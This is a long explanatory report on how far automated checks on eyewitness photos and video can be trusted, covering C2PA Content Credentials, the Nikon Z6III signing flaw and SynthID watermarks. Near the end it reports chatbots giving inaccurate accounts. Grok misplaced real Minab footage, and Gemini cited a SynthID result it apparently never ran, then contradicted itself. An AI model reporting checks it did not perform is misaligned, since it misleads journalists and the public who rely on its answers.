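# How far automated checks on eyewitness photos, video and testimony can be trusted

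## What verifying eyewitness media involves and which parts are now automated

Eyewitness media are photos, video, audio and accounts of an event from people outside the newsroom who say they were there. News organisations depend on them because a bystander with a phone is nearly always closer to a bombing or a flood than a reporter. Verification means checking whether the material is what its sender claims it is. Journalists used to do this almost entirely by hand, with search engines, maps and phone calls. Software now does part of it, and anyone with a browser can use much of that software. How far the results can be trusted depends a good deal on which part of the checking is automated.

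### The verifier's questions

Journalists have had a standard list of what to verify for over a decade. First Draft's *Visual Verification Guide* (2015), a folding card for newsrooms, lists five questions about a photo or video: whether it is the original version, who captured it, where, when and why. Under each question is a scale of possible answers in traffic-light colours, because verifiers can rarely be fully confident about every aspect of an eyewitness video. The audience cares about a further question, whether the caption is true. Verifiers can't look up that answer directly and have to infer it from their answers to the other five.

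In an invented example, an account unknown to the newsroom posts a 20-second video at 19:40 on a Tuesday. Someone seems to have filmed it on a phone from a balcony. A streak comes down behind a row of grain silos, there is a flash, the picture shakes and a man shouts. The caption names a port city in a country at war and reads "Missile strike on the port tonight".

The desk starts with the question of the original. A reverse image search looks for earlier copies of a picture by its visual content; for video, the verifier takes stills and searches with those. If a copy from last year turns up, the job is more or less finished, because whatever the clip shows, it is not tonight's strike. Suppose instead that the search turns up a longer copy, 26 seconds, which a different account put on Telegram eleven minutes earlier. This is an ordinary thing to happen. The version a journalist sees first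 is unlikely to be the original, as the Verification Handbook's chapter *Verifying Video* warns, and important traces can disappear when people cut and repost a video. Here, in the six missing seconds, the camera swings past a pharmacy sign. (Had the search found nothing at all, that would have been weak evidence. A brand-new fake has no earlier copies either.)

So the person who posted the clip probably did not film it, but the Telegram user may have. To find out, the verifier searches for the username and profile photo elsewhere, writes to the user, and asks for the file straight from the phone. She also asks which floor the balcony is on, which way it faces, and what the weather was like, since only a person on that balcony would know.

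The silos, the bend in the river and the pharmacy sign help show where the picture was taken. Working out a location from what a picture shows is called geolocation, and a whole investigation can depend on it. In 2018 BBC Africa Eye, an investigative unit, examined a video of a killing in Cameroon, which the country's communication minister had dismissed as an attempt to distort the facts. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the reporters began with the mountains in the background. A source told them that the ridge looked like one in the north of the country, and they checked it against Google Earth imagery of that area.

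Establishing when a clip was filmed is harder than it looks. The upload time gives only the latest time it could have been filmed, since anyone can upload an old video. Evidence for the earliest time has to come from the picture, such as the light, the weather or a crane that went up at the port last month. Using what a picture shows to establish when it was taken is called chronolocation.

Even if these checks confirm that the clip is genuine and shows the right port on the right night, the desk may still not know whether a missile caused the flash, as the caption claims. Grain dust can also explode, and a streak in a compressed phone video is weak evidence of a missile. To establish the cause, the desk would need other angles, debris or witnesses.

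For video, the greenest answer to each of the five questions on First Draft's card depends on the source. The verifier must have spoken to the person who sent or filmed the video, or checked the weather and shadows against the time and place that person gave. Searching and matching mostly get the verifier to the middle of the scale.

### What the software does

The Verification Plugin, a browser extension with over 140,000 users whose developers include the news agency AFP and the University of Sheffield, automates some of the work of verification. According to *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026), when a journalist pastes in a link, the plugin extracts the page's text, images, videos and links and sends them to several services at once. One service compares each image with a database of fakes that fact-checkers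 have debunked, and warns the journalist if it finds a match. Another checks web domains and social media accounts against lists of unreliable sources and known fact-checkers.

Those steps run automatically. For the rest, the journalist clicks on an image and gets a list of recommended tools: a magnifier, a reader for metadata (data about time, device and settings that a camera may store in a file), forensic analysis, a detector for synthetic images, a tool that estimates location, and a reader for signed provenance records. A file's provenance is who made it, with what device, where and when, and how it has changed since. The journalist decides which tools to run and how to interpret the results.

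This would be of limited help with the port clip, because a new fake is not in the database and an account that nobody has heard of is probably not on any list. Milner and colleagues also surveyed 72 people at a fact-checkers' conference, who rated their overall satisfaction with the assistant at 3.56 out of 5. That score measures whether journalists like the tool, not how often it is right.

The plugin bundles several kinds of tools, and newsrooms use others separately. Content Credentials, which follow the C2PA standard, are cryptographically signed records of a file's origin and edits. A watermark is an imperceptible signal that an AI tool embeds in the media it generates and that a matching detector can read. A forensic detector is a classifier trained to score how likely a file is to be AI-generated or manipulated, based on traces in the file itself. Chatbots are general-purpose AI systems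 that people now ask about pictures in everyday language.

| Family of tools | Question it can help answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse image search, databases of known fakes | Has this picture appeared before? | Whether the earliest copy found is the original |
| Content Credentials | Which device or program signed the file, and what edits followed? | Whether the caption is true |
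| Watermark detectors | Did one particular company's AI tool make this? | Files from every other tool |
| Forensic detectors | Does the file carry traces of AI generation or manipulation? | Who, where and when |
| Place and time estimators | Where and when could someone have filmed this? | Who filmed it, and what caused the event |
| Voice and account checks | Is the voice synthetic? Is the account what it seems? | Whether the witness is right |
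| Chatbots | Any of the above, in fluent prose | Whether evidence stands behind the answer |

In the table's middle column, only the chatbots cover whether a caption is true, because they can be asked anything. That does not make their answers reliable. X's chatbot Grok, for example, misidentified real footage of a wrecked school in Minab, Iran, as coming from Pakistan or Afghanistan.

### Three claims inside the word "real"

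Whether a clip is real, which tools often seem to settle, involves three claims: that no AI system made the file, that the file comes from its apparent source, and that the caption is true. Each needs its own evidence, and with the port clip, any one of them could easily be true while another is false.

If the silo footage were two years old and showed a port in another country, its caption would be false. But if no AI had made the footage, a forensic detector would still be correct to pass it as genuine.

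Suppose the Telegram user is, as he appears to be, a resident who filmed from his own balcony tonight, and the explosion was caused by grain dust. No AI was involved, and the source is reliable. If his phone signs its recordings, the signature will be valid. The caption is still false, this time because of one word. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Public content provenance for organizations* acknowledges that provenance gives factual information about the history of content "without making assertions about the value or truth of the content itself".

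Confirming that a video came from the person who posted it does not rule out AI either. The resident could have typed a description into a video generator and posted the output under his own name, in which case the file would come from him even though he had filmed nothing.

In an unusual case, the caption is true but everything else about the post is false. Suppose a missile hits a port and nobody films it, but an account seeking followers generates a video of the strike, credits it to an invented resident and captions it "Missile strike on the port tonight". Fact-checkers see similar cases. Full Fact's *Fake picture of human chain around Iranian power plant circulates online* examines an image that carried SynthID, the invisible watermark of Google's AI tools, and did not appear to match satellite pictures of the Bushehr plant. Yet Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, had also seen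 at least one report of people forming such a chain in Bushehr, which it could not independently confirm. Full Fact's *Viral image of Iran footballer holding pink school bag is AI* covers another synthetic picture, but genuine photographs from March show members of Iran's national team holding school bags in memory of the people killed at Minab. Both pictures were correctly identified as AI-generated, but it would have been wrong to infer from this that the events never happened.

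### How a check goes wrong

Detectors make two kinds of mistake, which account for most of the problems discussed later in this report. A false positive is genuine media that a tool flags as AI-generated or manipulated. If the resident's real footage is flagged, perhaps because a messaging app has heavily compressed it, the newsroom may discard real evidence of an attack or accuse an honest witness of fabrication. A false negative is AI-generated or manipulated media that a tool passes as genuine, which the newsroom may then broadcast as real.

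Which mistake is more common depends partly on the detector's threshold. Detectors usually produce a score and report a file as AI-generated if the score is above the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine files. The person reading the verdict often can't see what threshold was chosen. In the Verification Plugin, however, Milner and colleagues describe sliders that let users move the threshold for several of its text classifiers.

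How much to trust a detector's flag also depends on the base rate, the share of fakes among the files that reach the tool. A flag from the same detector is more likely to be right at a desk that checks only anonymous viral clips in wartime, where the base rate is high, than at a desk that checks everything its regular contributors send in, where it is low.

False positives matter more than they used to because people now dismiss real pictures as AI-generated, and a detector's mistake can seem to confirm the claim. *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (Tuquero, 2026) describes an X account that accused The New York Times of publishing an AI-generated image of crowds in Tehran. A photojournalist had taken the picture. During the same war, which began when the US and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, people claimed that real footage of the Israeli prime minister,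 Benjamin Netanyahu, was AI-generated, to support a rumour that he was dead. *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026) calls this "reverse disinformation". It was published by the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), which gathers monthly figures from a network of fact-checking organisations.

### What false eyewitness media consists of

A perfect AI detector could catch only the falsehoods that are AI-generated. Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify said in the Guardian's report on the 2026 Iran war that these now make up nearly half or more of the viral falsehoods his team debunks. In earlier wars, the falsehoods were mostly old or unrelated footage.

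Other counts come out lower. The 34 organisations that contributed to EDMO's March brief published 1,690 fact-checks that month, of which 338 (20%) concerned content made or manipulated with AI, equalling January's record. In June the share was 15% (210 of 1,361), according to EDMO's *Monthly Report no. 1* (2026). That was up from May, and EDMO thought a craze for AI-generated World Cup fan videos probably explained the rise. By October, Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) put AI-generated false content at nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks.

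These numbers probably conflict less than they seem to. EDMO and Full Fact count all their fact-checks, including those of written claims about vaccines or migration where no picture is in dispute, while Sardarizadeh was talking about viral content that reaches one team in a war. A count limited to visual media should be closer to his estimate, and the one in ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* is. For early 2026, it lists 616 claims that rest on old or out-of-context media and 503 that rest on AI images, AI videos or deepfakes. AI therefore accounts for about 45% of the two groups together, or about 40% if the 151 manipulated images that the site counts separately are included. The site appears to have sorted the claims by machine, so these figures are weak evidence.

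None of these figures, including the 20% and 45%, is the probability that the next clip a newsroom receives is synthetic. In its annual report, Full Fact (2026) says it suspected AI in four of its published fact-checks in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025. The growth is real, but Full Fact warns that fact-checkers choose which cases to write about, so the counts need not reflect how common AI-generated content is. A striking fake is more likely to get an article than a dull one.

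Most of the false material that isn't AI-generated is miscaptioned media, meaning genuine footage with a false place, date or event attached. In a separate analysis, EDMO found that this was still a large share of the false material about the Iran war. Tuquero gives typical examples. A photo on X supposedly showed Hezbollah and the Lebanese army capturing towns in northern Israel, but it showed a military exercise and Reuters had published it in May 2023. A huge explosion that users attributed to the war happened at a chemical warehouse in Tianjin, China, in 2015. Israeli analyst Tal Hagin told Tuquero that people were also passing off footage of Iranian strikes from April 2024, October 2024 and June 2025 as new. This is a harder problem because the country and type of event are right and only the date is wrong.

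The pattern has lasted. EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026) lists the five false stories that circulated most widely in Europe in September. EDMO classed one, about floods in Nepal and Tibet, as AI-generated, one as a mixture, and the other three simply as misleading, including a story about immigrant women queuing for free childcare in Amsterdam.

The two categories also overlap. In October 2026 people shared a video of a mushroom cloud as evidence of Ukrainian military losses. The video was AI-generated, and Full Fact's *AI mushroom cloud video shared with false claims it shows Ukraine* (2026) traces its circulation back to 2025. Finding an earlier copy could disprove the new caption without anyone establishing how the clip was made. Some fakes fit neither category. Chopra (2026), reporting for AFP in the first week of the Iran war, found video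 game footage being shared as footage of missile strikes. Such footage is not a camera recording, and it can be made without generative AI.

Even a perfect AI detector can help only with false eyewitness media that is synthetic. It would correctly find no sign of AI in the footage of the Tianjin explosion, and an editor in a hurry could easily take that result as permission to publish.

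## Signed records made by the camera: Content Credentials

If a camera signs each photo as it takes it, a newsroom can later check whether anyone has changed the file, instead of looking for traces of AI. The idea is older than today's image generators. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that his human rights organisation, WITNESS, began building such capture tools about fifteen years ago because people kept dismissing real footage from places like Syria as fake.

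Content Credentials use what is now the main standard, which comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The coalition has over 300 members and grew out of earlier projects at Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft.

### How the signing and checking work

Suppose the resident on the balcony had taken a still photo of the port with a camera that follows the standard. The camera first computes a hash of the image, a short string of characters derived from the file's bytes. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash, and there is no practical way to make a second picture with the same hash.

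Next the camera writes the record itself, called a manifest. *C2PA Content Credentials Explained* (C2PA, 2025) describes its three parts: assertions, a claim and a signature. The assertions are statements about the file. The standard defines 20 kinds and requires two, one that lists actions such as "created" or "edited" and one that contains the hash. Assertions can also record the time, the place and the camera model. The claim ties the assertions to the signer, and the signature covers both, so altering an assertion afterwards invalidates the signature.

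The camera makes the signature with a private key, a secret number that should never leave the device. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which comes in a certificate. An organisation called a certificate authority confirms in the certificate whose key it is. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to recognise a bank's site. The camera then contacts a time-stamp authority over the internet, and the authority signs the current time. A camera without a connection can get its time-stamp later, as long as the certificate has not expired.

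The time-stamp shows only that the file existed at that moment, so, like an upload time, it gives the latest time the resident could have taken the photo.

At the newsroom, a validator (a program or web page that reads the record) makes a series of checks:

| What the validator checks | What a failure usually means |
|---|---|
| Does a freshly computed hash match the one in the manifest? | The file changed after signing, perhaps only because an app resaved it |
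| Does the signature fit the public key? | The manifest is not the one the key's holder signed |
| Does the certificate lead back to an authority on C2PA's trust list? | The signer could be anybody, since anyone can make a certificate |
| Has the issuer revoked the certificate? | The issuer no longer stands behind the key or the device |

The record can survive editing. If the resident crops the photo in software that supports the standard, the software writes a new manifest that lists the original photo as an "ingredient", so the newsroom can trace the edits back to the capture.

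C2PA calls the hash a hard binding because it ties the manifest to one exact file. C2PA maintains that any change to the file will invalidate the manifest. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, disputes this. The standard allows an "exclusion range", a part of the file that the hash leaves out, and validators can't detect changes there. Some exclusion is unavoidable, since the manifest usually sits inside the file and can't contain a hash of itself. But the standard also doesn't guarantee that validators will detect changes to ordinary metadata, and the paper argues that they should. An editor should therefore take the date from the signed manifest, because the date shown by a general metadata reader may be unsigned.

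A hard binding breaks as soon as a messaging app recompresses the picture, so C2PA also offers soft bindings. The signer keeps a copy of the manifest in an online repository, and a program finds it using only the picture. The program can read an identifier from a watermark in the picture. This watermark has a different purpose from SynthID's, which marks AI output. The program can also compute a fingerprint from the visual content, which doesn't require adding anything to the picture.

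Fingerprints also match near-duplicates, so C2PA recommends that a person review the search results. This matters for news because a doctored copy can look very much like its original. A soft binding may lead the editor to a signed picture, but she still has to compare it with the one she is checking.

### What a valid record proves

If every check passes, the newsroom knows that a particular key signed the file and that nobody has altered the protected parts since. To conclude that a camera took the picture, the newsroom must also assume that the key is in a camera and that the camera signs only what comes through its lens. C2PA does not certify that the recorded information is true. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) says that content can be trusted only as far as whoever signed it.

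Even when both assumptions hold, the scene may not be real. C2PA's *Security Considerations*, a list of known threats to the standard, describes someone photographing a picture on a high-definition television. The camera correctly records and signs what came through the lens, and a viewer takes the result for a photo of a real event. The same method can make old footage look new, since filming a screen that shows the 2015 Tianjin explosion produces a valid record with the date of the refilming.

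Some manufacturers are working on ways to detect photos taken of a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* describes a check that the camera captured a three-dimensional subject and not a flat image on a screen. A footnote on the same page says the service does not verify whether a photo shows what people claim it shows. A depth check would not detect a staged scene, for example. Apple introduced its own signed photos in September 2026, and Gregory notes that the company's technical paper does not specify whether Apple's fraud analysis looks for pictures of screens.

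heise online's *Photo news*, a column on the German technology site, argues that the trick matters less than critics think. A record can include who took the picture, where and when. If an unknown person in a village photographs the US president off a monitor, hardly anyone will believe the picture. A well-known agency photographer standing in front of the White House is credible before anyone checks a signature. For agency photos this seems right to a large extent. It does not help much with eyewitness media, where the photographer usually *is* an unknown person, often in a place few readers have heard of.

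### The Nikon Z6III

In September 2025, a camera was publicly shown to sign pictures that were not its own. Nikon had released firmware for its Z6III camera on 27 August that added the Nikon Authenticity Service, which no earlier Nikon product had offered. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and at creators who need a high level of trustworthiness.

About a week later Adam Horshack, a photographer, showed that the camera would sign an image it had not taken. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*, one of the camera's shooting modes accepted a picture from a second camera that had no signing function, and the Nikon signed the result. The online verification tool of the Content Authenticity Initiative, the Adobe-founded group that promotes the standard, then passed the image. The signature was genuine, and Horshack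 had obtained it without breaking the cryptography. In the following weeks he also got the camera to sign a wholly AI-generated image of a pug in a pilot's uniform flying a jet.

Nikon suspended the service and then revoked every certificate it had issued. It told users by email that the credentials on their photos "cannot be used as proof of provenance", according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*. Honest users therefore lost the proof for photos they had taken normally. C2PA allows revocation to be limited to signatures from a certain period, but this fault had existed since the service's first day, so there was no unaffected period to exempt.

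The revocation only partly worked. A camera that already held a certificate could go on signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud. Online validators also still accepted the forged files, because by default they did not check whether a certificate had been revoked. The code for that check existed, and when Horshack forced it to run, his forgeries failed validation. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source validator, to run the check by default, a change Nikon could not make itself.

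Nikon promised to announce when the service resumed. Almost a year later, on 25 August 2026, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) noted that it was still disabled. Nikon released another firmware update for the Z6III, version 2.01, on 14 October. The changes listed in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) include support for more lenses and a fix for overexposed burst photos, but nothing on C2PA or signing. Until Nikon announces otherwise, a newsroom should treat a signed Z6III photo as unsigned. It should also find out whether its own validator checks for revocation.

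Google has the same problem as Nikon. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presents an AI-generated image with a valid record from Google's Pixel camera app, which holds the highest security rating C2PA currently defines. A valid camera signature is still good evidence in most cases, since few people who post fakes for followers will go to so much trouble, but a government that wants one convincing atrocity photo might.

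### Why a missing record proves little

Most pictures reach a newsroom with no signed record. Credentials are opt-in, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths strip them. C2PA signatures make tampering detectable, but they don't prevent anyone from deleting the whole manifest.

*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (The Washington Post, 2025) tested whether social platforms preserve Content Credentials. Reporters generated a video with Sora, OpenAI's video tool, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials naming OpenAI as the issuer, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. None of the eight kept the record or let users see it. Only YouTube disclosed anything, in a description that viewers had to click to open, which said "Altered or synthetic content" but did not mention AI. Several of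 the companies involved sit on C2PA's steering committee.

The Post used a synthetic clip, but a platform that discards OpenAI's record will presumably discard a camera's too. YouTube is a partial exception because it labels uploads that arrive with suitable credentials "Captured with a camera". PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024) described the label when it was new. Viewers who see it have to rely on YouTube's reading of the record.

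Later tests instead measured whether platforms label AI content. In its first audit, in 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them. Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, at 67%. YouTube labelled roughly half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

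These figures are only indirect evidence about camera records, since a platform can read a record, add a label and then discard the record. They do show that platforms read the records inconsistently. According to the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, Pinterest picked up the C2PA data in OpenAI's files but not in Google's.

How much a missing record should count against a picture depends on how many genuine pictures have one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the genuine files a desk receives carry a valid camera record, and 0.1% of the fakes do. Then 95% of the genuine files and 99.9% of the fakes have no record. A missing record is only about 1.05 times as probable for a fake as for a genuine file, so it should hardly change an editor's mind. But a valid record is 50 times as probable for a genuine file as for a fake.

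A missing record would be suspicious if nearly every camera signed its pictures and nearly every platform kept the records. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that treating absence as suspicious assumes a fairly centralised environment, no adversaries, and the necessary infrastructure on many different hosts. Wartime social media is very far from these conditions. For now, the practical step is to ask the witness to send the original file in a way that does not recompress it, because the phone may still hold a record that Telegram or X would have stripped.

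### Which devices sign pictures in late 2026

Often there will be no signed record on the phone either. Leica sold the first consumer camera with Content Credentials, the M11-P, in October 2023, and professional equipment has led adoption since. Sony offers signing on supported cameras in its Alpha and Cinema Line ranges, with a licence that costs $24.99 a year. Stout, in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*, reports that Sony also opened its Camera Verify service to individual photographers in December 2026. The service issues shareable reports on how a photo was made, but for individuals it covers only still images.

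The camera app on Google's Pixel phones follows the C2PA standard. Apple chose a separate system, Reference Image, for the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. *Apple Reference Image* (Apple, 2026) objects that C2PA-based systems attach their data after capture, so an attacker who controls the phone's software could alter the picture before the phone signs it. In Apple's system, the sensor itself signs the raw pixels, and the phone keeps the result as a "digital negative". If the owner later wants a viewable version, Apple's servers check the signatures, process the image and sign it with Apple's key.

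Apple's approach also improves on the ordinary time-stamp. The phone fetches a signed time from Apple every 15 minutes on average and puts the latest one into the record. It fetches another after the photo is taken. Together they give an earliest and a latest time for the capture, which helps verifiers because the earliest time is usually the hard one to establish. The times would not help with a photo of a screen, since they refer to when the sensor fired.

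Few eyewitnesses will have such a record. Apple's mode works only on the main camera of its newest and most expensive phones, and the owner must switch it on beforehand. Someone who has just heard an explosion will probably use the ordinary camera. Neither Apple's Reference Image nor Sony's service for individuals would cover the clip of the silos, because it is a video.

### The case for requiring credentials at agencies

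Photo agencies are in a much better position. By September 2025, Sony was working with the Associated Press, Canon with Reuters and Nikon with Agence France-Presse, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. The article raises the concern that separate partnerships will fragment a standard that was meant to be common. This concern is reasonable for newspapers that buy from all three agencies, but it matters less within a single agency.

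An agency can decide which cameras its photographers carry, which software its picture desk uses and how files travel between them. If it requires a record at every step, a staff photo that arrives without credentials is an anomaly that somebody can investigate the same day. The agency can also be stricter than the public tools. C2PA's *Security Considerations* describes validators that accept only the certificates of a limited set of sources. An agency could run one of these on its own photographers' files and require the revocation check that the public validators skipped in the Nikon case.

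A signed original also helps a publisher defend a real photo that someone dismisses as AI-generated, as happened to The New York Times with its Tehran picture. The publisher can produce the original, and outsiders can check it for themselves.

The requirement would need exceptions. An agency that had relied only on the Z6III would have lost the proof for all its pictures with one email. Cameras also break, and freelancers use their own, which may not sign pictures. The stronger objection is that editors used to signed pictures from staff could start rejecting unsigned ones, including nearly all the pictures bystanders send.

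### Witnesses who must stay anonymous

A signed record puts some witnesses at risk. A manifest may contain the time, place and device, and a person who films soldiers from a balcony can usually be found with less information than that. C2PA makes identity optional, allows pseudonyms, and lets people redact sensitive assertions, though the manifest still shows that something was redacted.

Removing the name may not be enough to keep a photographer anonymous, though. Apple warns in its paper that C2PA-based systems can tie a picture to a public identity, which may belong to a device rather than a person. If a camera signs everything with the same recognisable certificate, an investigator can trace an anonymous photo of a shooting and a holiday photo on the owner's public page to the same camera. Apple says it designed Reference Image so that outsiders can't tell whether two pictures came from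 one phone, since they all end up with Apple's signature. Gregory, who has spent years on this problem, credits Apple with separating trust in an image from the photographer's identity.

Developers have pointed out that this anonymity depends on Apple's cloud, as InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports. Gregory also explains that the Reference Image keeps whatever the owner later removes from the normal photo, so a witness who blurs a neighbour's face and then sends both versions still exposes the neighbour.

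A newsroom can reduce the risk by checking the record privately and publishing a copy without it. If the newsroom has its own certificate, it can sign that copy so that readers can verify who published it. Readers still can't verify the original capture themselves and have to trust the newsroom's account of what it checked, but that is an acceptable limitation when the witness could go to prison.

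## Invisible watermarks that mark AI-generated media

A watermark is embedded in an image's pixels, so it stays with them even if an app drops the signed record stored alongside the image. Companies that make image generators watermark their tools' output, whereas cameras attach signed records to the photos they take.

Newsrooms are most likely to encounter SynthID, a watermark that Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, announced in August 2023. Google has since put it into more than 180 billion images and videos, according to The News International's *Google opens SynthID detector* (2026). OpenAI and a few other companies now use it too.

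### How the mark gets in and how a detector finds it

A scheme much simpler than SynthID illustrates the principle. In a picture of 250,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 255, a program makes every pixel one step brighter or darker, following a secret pattern of pluses and minuses. The change is too small to see. To test for the mark, the detector adds up the brightness of all the "plus" pixels and subtracts the brightness of all the "minus" pixels. In an unmarked picture the two sums roughly cancel. In a marked picture every pixel adds one step to the total, which comes out about 250,000 higher. If brightness varies randomly by about 20 steps from pixel to pixel, chance would typically move the total by only 10,000 (20 times the square root of 250,000), so the signal is 25 times as large as the noise.

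The mark can survive cropping and compression because it is spread so widely. Cropping the picture to a quarter of its area reduces the signal to 62,500, but it also reduces the noise to 5,000, so the ratio is still 12.5. If compression removes two thirds of every nudge in the full picture, the ratio is about 8. A detector that wrongly flags one unmarked picture in a thousand needs a ratio of only about 3.

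Real pictures are less tidy than this. The simple scheme also has a serious weakness, because after a crop or a slight rotation the detector can no longer match each pixel to its sign.

SynthID avoids this problem by using two neural networks instead of a fixed pattern. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder, which takes a finished image and returns a nearly identical one containing the mark, and a decoder, which takes any image and returns a score. Google trains the two together, limiting how visibly the encoder may change the image. During training, software randomly crops, rotates, recompresses or recolours the encoder's output, and the decoder must still distinguish marked images from unmarked ones. Training therefore favours marks that survive ordinary edits. The mark also depends on the image's content, which makes it harder to copy onto another image.

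To turn the score into a verdict, Google's researchers compare it with the scores of images known to be marked or unmarked, and decide what share of unmarked images they are willing to wrongly flag. The system can abstain when a score fits neither group well.

A SynthID mark can also carry a short message that distinguishes between the companies sharing the system, which helps fact-checkers find out whose tool made a picture. In September 2026, a picture circulated showing the British home secretary wearing a keffiyeh as a hijab. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) explains that the picture's watermark pointed to OpenAI's tools.

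### How much damage the mark survives

Gowal and colleagues tested a version of SynthID that Google offers to partners, using 10,000 photographs and 30 common edits, including crops, filters, compression and overlaid text. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of unmarked photos, the decoder found 99.98% of the marks under ordinary edit settings, 99.72% with each edit at its harshest, and 98.06% with combinations of the harshest edits. The best rival watermark had a detection rate of 90.62% under ordinary settings. These figures come from SynthID's developer and are for a different version from the one in Google's products. Still, the test used edits that pictures go through when people share them, and SynthID outperformed its rivals by a large margin.

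The watermark can still be lost in ordinary ways. The EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, saw Google's detector miss a photo of a screen that was displaying a Google AI image. This is a problem for newsrooms that also rely on Content Credentials, because photographing a screen can also give a synthetic picture a valid camera record.

SynthID's results do not carry over to other companies' watermarks. Meta uses its own, called Content Seal. In July 2026 a Reuters analysis cited by the EBU found that Meta's checker failed to recognise some of Meta's own AI images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may remove the signal.

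All of this, including the 99.98% figure, concerns accidental damage and doesn't show how well SynthID withstands deliberate removal. Gowal and colleagues say perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. According to the EBU, people have already built tools that they claim can strip SynthID marks.

### Whose marks the public can now check

Until recently, most people who wanted to test a picture for SynthID had to ask Gemini, Google's chatbot. A separate website, the SynthID Detector, had been in a pilot for journalists and researchers since May 2025. Google opened it to everyone on 7 October 2026, according to *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists the companies whose output the detector covers as Google and partners including OpenAI, NVIDIA, the South Korean internet company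 Kakao and, soon, Apple.

Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, points out that the older checkers, Gemini and OpenAI's site, are narrower because each reads only its own company's marks. The table below combines his account with the EBU's overview from earlier in the autumn and Google's help page for Gemini.

| Checker | Whose marks it reads | Practical limits |
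|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector | Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA, Kakao; Apple to follow | Requires a Google, Apple or OpenAI account |
| Gemini | Google | Videos under 90 seconds; about ten image checks a day |
| OpenAI's checker | OpenAI | Still images and audio, no video |
| Meta's checker | Meta | Videos up to 50 MB |
| TikTok's checker | ByteDance tools such as TikTok and CapCut | Preview; images up to 20 MB |

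The list of partners covers fewer AI generators than it seems to. NVIDIA applies the mark to the output of its own Cosmos models, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site, but many other companies' generators also run on NVIDIA's chips. PPC Land also names the voice company ElevenLabs as an adopter, but Google's list leaves it out. OpenAI joined only in May 2026, so the detector can't be expected to find a mark in pictures its tools made before then. Open-source models outside the scheme leave no SynthID mark.

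### What a mark proves, and what its absence proves

A detected mark is strong evidence that a participating company's AI made or altered the file. A hoax picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell is a best-case example. After he went into hospital in June 2026 and largely disappeared from public view, an image spread on Reddit and X that seemed to show him in distress in a hospital bed, covered in tubes. The fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID mark in it that had survived screenshots and reposting. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) called this an unusual real-world demonstration.

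The watermark allowed Snopes to show that the picture was synthetic without finding the original photograph or reaching the hospital, which saves a fact-checker a lot of time. It could not show whether the senator was gravely ill.

Finding no mark is much weaker evidence than finding one. *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, Google's help page for Gemini, states that a mark may become undetectable after many alterations, and that a minor edit may never carry a detectable one. The page therefore goes too far when it also states that if Gemini detects no SynthID mark, Google's AI did not create or edit the file. Another company's AI could also have made the file, as the page correctly notes.

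A detected watermark is much stronger evidence than a missing one. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of the fakes that reach a desk come from tools whose marks the detector can read, and that it finds nearly all of those marks but also flags 0.1% of genuine pictures. A detected mark is then 400 times as probable for a fake as for a genuine picture. But the detector finds no mark in 60% of the fakes and 99.9% of the genuine pictures. If it finds none in the port clip, an editor who thought the clip as likely to be fake as real should lower her estimate that it is fake from 50% to about 38%, which helps but is not nearly enough to publish on. If she suspects a government with its own video generator, the detector could read marks on almost none of that government's fakes, so finding no mark should not change her estimate.

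### Three wrong or disputed answers

In January 2026 the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong looking composed during her arrest. Less than an hour later, the White House posted the same scene on X with Levy Armstrong in tears. According to The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide*, the outlet's reporters gave the White House version to Gemini and asked about SynthID. Gemini answered that SynthID results pointed to Google's AI, and The Intercept published that. Google's staff could not reproduce the result, so the reporters tried again. This time Gemini did not mention SynthID and called the picture an authentic photograph. When they asked again within the hour, Gemini answered that, based on a SynthID analysis, Google's AI had not made the image.

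The "authentic photograph" answer was the chatbot's failure. The answer cited no watermark test and described a crying woman as stoic. A watermark test also can't establish that a photograph is authentic.

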